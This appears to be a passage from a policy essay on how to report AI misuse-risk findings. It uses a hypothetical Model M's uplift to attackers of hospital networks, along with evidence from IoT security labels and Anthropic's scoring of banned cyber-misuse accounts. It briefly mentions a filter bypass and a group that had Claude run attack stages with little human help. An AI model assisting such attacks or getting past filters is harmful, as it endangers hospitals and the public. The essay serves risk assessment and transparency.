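Research on choosing hospitals suggests that an immediate improvement in people's choices may not last. LSE researchers asked people to choose a hospital online and tested them again six weeks later. Some got feedback on the quality of the hospital they picked, and others were prompted to think about what they wanted. IESE Insight, describing what seems to be the same experiment, reports that feedback led more people to choose a good hospital at the time but didn't necessarily help them choose better later without it. The people prompted to think did worst on the later task.

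Those were prompts rather than formats, so the experiment doesn't show whether people remember a grade better than a table.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a table of attackers against access routes for an AI model. An experiment on one would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly give each participant one of four reports on Model M:

1. A headline verdict: "Model M is high risk."
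2. Two or three paragraphs with every finding and its percentages.
3. A table with words in the cells, such as "small gain" and "large gain".
4. A table with percentages in the cells, such as "1% → 6%".

The paragraphs and the table of percentages would contain the same information, so any difference in how well readers understand them would be due to the layout. Comparing the two tables, which would have the same layout, would show the effect of the labels. The researchers should print both tables without colours, since red alone makes people think a risk is greater.

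Each participant would then answer questions on all four tasks. For the choice, they would read about Models A and B in the same format as before.

| Task | Question | Answer from the full findings |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | How likely is a novice to succeed through the programming interface? | 6% |
| Finding | How much would an expert gain from stolen weights? | Nobody has tested this |
| Comparing | Who gains more percentage points from stolen weights, the novice or the state team? | The novice, by 20 points to 1 |
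| Comparing | Who is more likely to succeed with stolen weights? | The state team, by 96% to 21% |
| Choosing | You run a clinic that no state would attack. Which model adds less harm for you? | Model A, by 110 units to 150 |
| Choosing | You run a weapons laboratory that novices can't harm. Which model adds less harm for you? | Model B, by 10 units to 140 |
| Remembering, a week later | Which attacker gained most from stolen weights in the tests? | The novice |

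The two comparison questions check whether readers can tell uplift from ability. Someone who answers "the state team" to both has probably confused them.

Readers of the headline verdict won't have the facts to answer most of these questions, so every question needs the option "the report doesn't give this information", which would often be their correct answer. If many of them confidently pick an attacker instead, the verdict has misled them as well as left out information. The same option would show whether readers of the tables take "not tested" to mean "no risk".

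According to the formula used earlier for uplift trials, the experiment would need about 385 people in each group, or 1,540 in total, to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who choose correctly. If a third of them didn't return a week later, it would have to start with about 2,300 to have enough for the memory question. Sutherland and colleagues recruited more than 2,300 for their two experiments. The researchers should choose one main comparison in advance, because with four formats and seven questions some differences will appear by chance.

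Officials, journalists and security managers are most likely to use such a report, although members of the public are easy to recruit. Some of these professionals have years of practice with risk matrices, and people with that experience did comparatively well with the standard grid in the flood experiments. A separate trial with 55 professionals in each group could detect a rise from 50% to 75%, but would miss a much smaller one.

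Half of the participants should have only two minutes to read. The full table might work better than the other formats when people have plenty of time and worse when they are in a hurry. If so, results from unhurried volunteers would be a poor guide to what a minister will understand when reading between meetings.

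## Can a report give a headline and the detail without misleading?

A busy minister may read only the first sentence of a report on Model M, while an adviser may read the table and an outside reviewer may want the trial data. A layered report tries to suit all three by opening with a short conclusion and then giving the supporting detail in stages.

### Three layers for Model M

The top layer is a sentence that names an attacker, an access route and a finding. A small table comes next, then the evidence. For Model M, the small table could condense the full table's twelve cells to six. As before, the figures are an attacker's chances of shutting down the hospital's network, first without the model and then with it.

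| Attacker | Routes open now | Stolen weights, if the attacker has them |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% → 6%, medium confidence | 1% → 21%, low confidence |
| Expert | 30% → 48%, low confidence | Not tested |
| State team | 95% → 96%, low confidence | 95% → 96%, low confidence |

"Routes open now" covers the public app and the programming interface. If the two gave different results, the cell shows the larger gain. Averaging them would have put the novice's chance at 4%, which is wrong for both routes.

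The evidence for each cell should include who took part in the trial, how many people there were, which tools they had without the model, which model version they used and which safeguards were on. A reader who doubts the expert's 48% should be able to go straight from that cell to the trial.

### Rewriting "safe" and "dangerous"

Suppose the developer wants to open the report with "Model M is safe", while a critic writes that "Model M is dangerous". Each may have a real finding in mind. Here are the two claims in full:

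- **Safe:** "In October 2026, Model M's public app, with its safeguards on, raised a novice's estimated chance of shutting down a hospital's network from 1% to 2%."
- **Dangerous:** "With stolen weights and no safeguards, Model M would raise a novice's estimated chance of shutting down a hospital's network from 1% to 21%."

Both sentences are accurate. The developer and the critic can now argue about something specific, such as how likely theft is. But a developer free to choose between the two sentences will probably choose the milder one.

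### A rule for the headline

A simple rule would prevent that: the headline may never be milder than the worst tested cell.

To apply it, the assessors must define "worst" before they see the results. Through the routes open now, the expert has the largest gain in percentage points, but the novice has the largest relative gain. If the assessors can choose the measure afterwards, they can also choose which attacker appears in the headline. The examples here use percentage points.

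Across the whole table, the worst tested cell is the novice with stolen weights, who gains 20 points. A headline about that cell alone could mislead, because a novice is very unlikely to get the weights unless someone else leaks them. A reasonable compromise is to apply the rule twice, once to the routes open now and once to theft, and to keep the results together:

> Access to Model M through its programming interface raised an expert's estimated chance of shutting down a hospital's network from 30% to 48% (October 2026, low confidence). If the weights leaked, a novice's chance could rise from 1% to 21% (low confidence). Nobody has tested what an expert could do with the weights.

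The last sentence is there because a rule that covers only tested combinations rewards developers for not testing. If the developer had skipped the trial with experts, the largest tested gain through the open routes would have been the novice's 5 points, and the headline would have been milder for the same model. The headline should therefore mention any untested combination that could plausibly be worse.

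Low confidence shouldn't exempt a cell from the rule either. Otherwise, assessors could keep an awkward finding out of the headline by calling it uncertain.

The rule is for choosing which finding goes at the top, not for choosing whether to release the model. It also doesn't account for the number of attackers or the damage they would do. Assessors with good estimates of harm could base the headline on those estimates instead.

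### A pass mark for household devices

Security labels for cameras, smart speakers and other connected household devices are a useful precedent. In 2021 an executive order required the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop criteria for such a label. The criteria were to reflect "increasingly comprehensive levels of testing", which could have led to a graded label.

NIST's *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumer Internet of Things (IoT) Products* (2022) instead recommends a pass mark with a web address or scannable code that leads to more detail. A product either has the label or doesn't. The online layer should explain what the label means, which criteria the product met and when it received the label. It should also warn that a labelled product isn't necessarily more secure than an unlabelled one.

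NIST gave its fullest reasons in a companion paper on software, *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling of Consumer Software* (2022). The criteria set a single minimum standard, so there was nothing for higher grades to measure. NIST also thought a pass mark would be easier to understand, because buyers wouldn't have to work out which grade suited their situation. Many buyers lack the time or expertise to do that.

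It was also unclear what a higher grade should mean. NIST's draft *Consumer Cybersecurity Labeling for IoT Products* (2021) listed several possibilities. A scheme could set stricter requirements for risky devices, such as stoves and baby monitors, or for devices with risky uses, such as a camera in a security system. It could also give higher grades for tougher testing. According to NIST's *Report for the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs* (2022), people who commented on the plans saw limited value in grades that ignored how someone would use the product.

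This is close to the argument that an AI safety verdict means little without a context, but NIST instead recommended one minimum standard for every context.

That makes sense for someone choosing a baby monitor, but it is a weaker argument for a pass mark on AI misuse, because no agreed minimum standard exists and many readers of a risk report are specialists. NIST wrote its recommendations for home users and excluded more technical communication with experts. The precedent therefore supports linking a short statement to further detail, but not reducing the statement to "pass".

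The US Cyber Trust Mark follows the same general design, but there is no evidence yet from American shops. *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that labelled products still weren't on sale in October.

The Federal Communications Commission, which runs the programme, has proposed that manufacturers renew their certification every three years. The commission is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). So the context that NIST left off the label could affect how often someone checks a product.

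Three years would be far too long for an AI finding, given how quickly OpenAI's models went from failing the Zero Energy hacking test to passing it. A headline about Model M should expire when the developer changes the model, its safeguards or how people can access it, or when its weights leak.

### Singapore's four levels

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* gives two main reasons for Singapore's choice of a graded label: buyers can identify products with better security, and manufacturers have an incentive to improve because they can stand out from competitors. A pass mark gives manufacturers no reward for exceeding the minimum.

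The table combines descriptions from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) For Consumers* with details from *IoT labels’ impact on security and privacy concerns* by Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb.

| Level | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basics such as unique default passwords and software updates | The manufacturer |
| 2 | All the mandatory requirements of an international standard | The manufacturer |
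| 3 | Level 2, plus secure design from the start and tests of the software | An independent laboratory |
| 4 | Level 3, plus testers who try to break in | An independent laboratory |

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 depends on what the product does, while the later steps depend largely on how thoroughly somebody has checked it. A Level 2 device might be as secure as a Level 4 device that has had more testing. A report on AI misuse should keep each finding separate from the confidence in it, so that readers don't read weak evidence as high risk or strong evidence as low risk.

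Singapore's agreements with other countries also show that pass marks can hide differences in testing. Singapore treats Germany's pass mark as equal to its own Level 2. It treated Finland's as equal to Level 3 until August 2025, when the arrangement ended because Finland was closing its scheme. A shopper who saw only the German and Finnish labels couldn't have known that one required an independent test and the other didn't.

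By 2023, the levels had not led most manufacturers to apply for a higher level. Slides from ITU (2023), the United Nations' telecoms agency, show that 82% of applications in Singapore were for Level 1 and 10% were for Levels 3 and 4. Manufacturers may have seen little reward for the extra testing, or may have wanted to start at the lowest level. The figures can't show whether a pass mark would have worked better.

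### How buyers respond

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (2020), Johnson, Blythe and colleagues report testing several security labels on consumers. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for better functions. Participants' comments gave no sign that the labels had created a false sense of security.

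The exception matters when a graded label is voluntary, because a manufacturer with a poor grade might sell more by leaving the label off. An AI developer has a similar reason not to publish a bad headline, so a headline rule would work best if the developer had to publish a report.

Chiang and colleagues directly compared a pass mark with a graded label. They showed 179 US adults a smart speaker, with or without a label, and described one of several labelling schemes. Any label made people less concerned about security and privacy. They found no significant difference between a pass mark and a two-level label, or between schemes that relied on the manufacturer's own checks and schemes that required an outside audit.

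The study had only about 26 people in each of its seven groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference. It also measured how worried people were, not whether they understood the label. Still, the audit result is a reason not to assume that readers will discount a reassuring headline based on weak evidence. If confidence is low, the headline should include that.

### A score on top of a grid

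Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse also combines a short verdict with detailed findings. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein mapped each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used database of attack techniques. The resulting grid has 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, grouped under 14 tactics such as lateral movement.

The researchers also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). The score is the sum of three parts: the threat posed by the person using the account, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. The total puts the account in one of four bands, from low to critical.

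Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, so the result is zero if any part is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because one missing part can stop it. But Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserved attention, and thought multiplication would hide some of them. The invented figures below show why, with each part scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, and totals out of 100.

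| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who accidentally makes a working attack tool | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 50 |
| Criminal who has working malware but no known victim | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Criminal who gets some help with a minor attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 50 |

Multiplying the three parts would give the first two accounts a score of zero, although the model had helped both a great deal. Adding the parts gives them scores above zero, but the beginner and the minor criminal get the same score for quite different reasons, so someone deciding what to do about them would need to see each part. A score of 50 also doesn't mean a 50% chance of a successful attack.

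Anthropic's score can't always be worked out from the grid below it. The highest-scoring account, at 100, belonged to a group whose spying campaign Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The account used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack with little human help, and ATT&CK has no entry for that.

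The rule for Model M requires that readers be able to find the headline in the table. Anthropic could meet this requirement by adding a column showing how independently the AI worked. It is already discussing with MITRE how the database might cover such behaviour.

The study also gives some support for merging the app and the programming interface in the small table. Accounts that used Anthropic's chat app, programming interface or coding tools had statistically indistinguishable levels of risk. But Anthropic controlled all three routes, so the result doesn't justify merging them with stolen or downloadable weights.

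### Detail that could help attackers

A table of findings might show attackers which model to use and what to ask it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests discusses this problem and the risk that publicity about misuse may give people the idea. It proposes different versions for different readers. The last column applies the proposal to Model M.

| Readers | What the Forum would usually share | Equivalent for Model M |
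|---|---|---|
| The public | General methods, type of participants, main findings, overall risk level and limits of the study | The small table |
| Trusted researchers and agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods and results | Success rates for each step of the attack |
| The developer and, if appropriate, the government | Specific weaknesses in the model | The wording that got past a filter |

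The Forum would allow wider sharing of a weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

Knowing that stolen weights would raise their chance of success to 21% is of little practical use to a novice, who would gain more from knowing which step the model helps with most. If even the total seems too sensitive, the public table could use broad bands, such as a gain of under 2 points, 2 to 10 points, or more than 10, while regulators would still get the exact figures.

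Some experts told the Forum that developers should publish more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. This is sensible, because such evidence gives attackers little help and outsiders need it to check the claim. But the public would then get far more detail about reassuring results than about alarming ones.

The headline rule should therefore apply to the full table, including any cells the public can't see. A developer that withheld the expert's result could still state in the headline that one class of attacker gains more than 10 points through the programming interface. Somebody outside the company would have to check the headline, since the Forum's members are AI developers, which may have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep results private.

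### Detail that buries the worst finding

Bad news is easy to hide in a long report. Few people would notice an alarming result on page 140 of a document like Anthropic's August risk report.

If every report used the same rows and columns in the same order, readers would at least know where to look and could see when something was missing. Developers don't yet do this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting standard called STREAM. The three reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, but each included useful details that the other two left out. Someone who read only one of them would have had trouble spotting the gaps.

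A fixed order doesn't help readers who never reach the table, so the headline rule puts the worst tested finding in the opening lines, however long the report is.

### Figures that look too exact

The expert's 48% comes from a step trial, which combines several estimates. Printing the result to the nearest percentage point may suggest that the assessors know more than they do.

Keeping the figure and adding a confidence rating is better than replacing the figure with a vague label, as long as the report defines its ratings. For example, "low confidence" could mean that the true gain might be less than half the estimate or more than double it, so the expert's estimated gain of 18 points could really be below 9 or above 36.

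Uncertainty can also affect which finding belongs in the headline. If the expert's true gain were 4 points, the novice's gain of 5 would be the largest through the open routes. Assessors should check whether a plausible change in one estimate would put a different attacker in the headline and, if so, name both.

Guru and colleagues did a similar check by removing technical skill from their score calculation. The six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). This shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on how Anthropic judged skill, but it doesn't show that the score measures danger correctly.

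### When the press quotes only the top line

Reporters may ignore everything below the headline, as many did with the NCSC's forecasts. The best protection is a headline that makes sense on its own. "Model M is high risk" doesn't, because the attacker and the access route appear only in the table.

The three sentences proposed for Model M are too long for a newspaper headline, so the developer should also supply a short version, such as "AI model helps expert hackers attack hospitals, tests suggest". At 61 characters, it is four longer than the headline Reuters ran in 2024. It omits the access route and the size of the gain but keeps the type of attacker. An editor could still delete "expert", but coverage of the NCSC's forecasts mostly followed the agency's emphasis, so wording the press release carefully is worthwhile.

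### When authors change the top line

A developer that wants to sell Model M has a reason to soften the headline. The rule makes softening easier to catch, because anyone can compare the headline with the table.

A summary can also make a finding sound stronger than it is. The NCSC's 2024 press release did this with ransomware, and Anthropic did something similar with its study of banned accounts. In that study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), published the same day, gives both percentages but leaves out that caveat. Someone who read only the summary might attribute the whole increase to attackers' behaviour.

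The headline should therefore be exactly as strong as the cell it comes from. The safest method is to copy the cell's figures, date and confidence mark into the headline.

A headline that copies the table exactly will still mislead if the table is wrong. A developer could define "expert" narrowly, choose a generous baseline or give the testers too little time. Chiang and colleagues mention a 2010 investigation in which US government auditors obtained the Energy Star efficiency label for fake products, including a "gas-powered alarm clock". Energy Star is one of the best-known US pass marks, and NIST used it as an example. The headline rule can't replace outside checks on the tests.

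### Whether readers open the next layer

Most of the evidence on this comes from household devices, and it is not encouraging. NIST recommended a scannable code but acknowledged that it was unclear how many buyers would use it. Chiang and colleagues report that people are reluctant to scan such codes because they find scanning inconvenient or don't trust the codes.

*Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?* describes a survey of 518 people who had bought connected devices. The researchers showed them three labels with different amounts of information and taught some of them what the QR code was for. The teaching improved understanding of the code but only modestly affected whether people scanned it. People preferred the two more detailed labels and used them correctly.

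This suggests the small table for Model M should be on the same page as the headline, with only the evidence behind a link. It also suggests NIST may have been too cautious about how much detail buyers would accept on the label itself. However, people taking a survey may read more carefully than shoppers.

There is less evidence about reports on AI. The one-page card that Bogucka and colleagues tested had a code linking to the full assessment, but they didn't measure how many people would use it. They don't think a card can replace a detailed report, particularly when someone needs evidence that a system complies with the law.

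Developers could collect better evidence themselves. If Model M's report were online, its developer could count how many visitors opened the evidence behind each cell. The developer could also put the table on the first page for half the visitors and behind a link for the rest, then ask both groups which attacker gained most.
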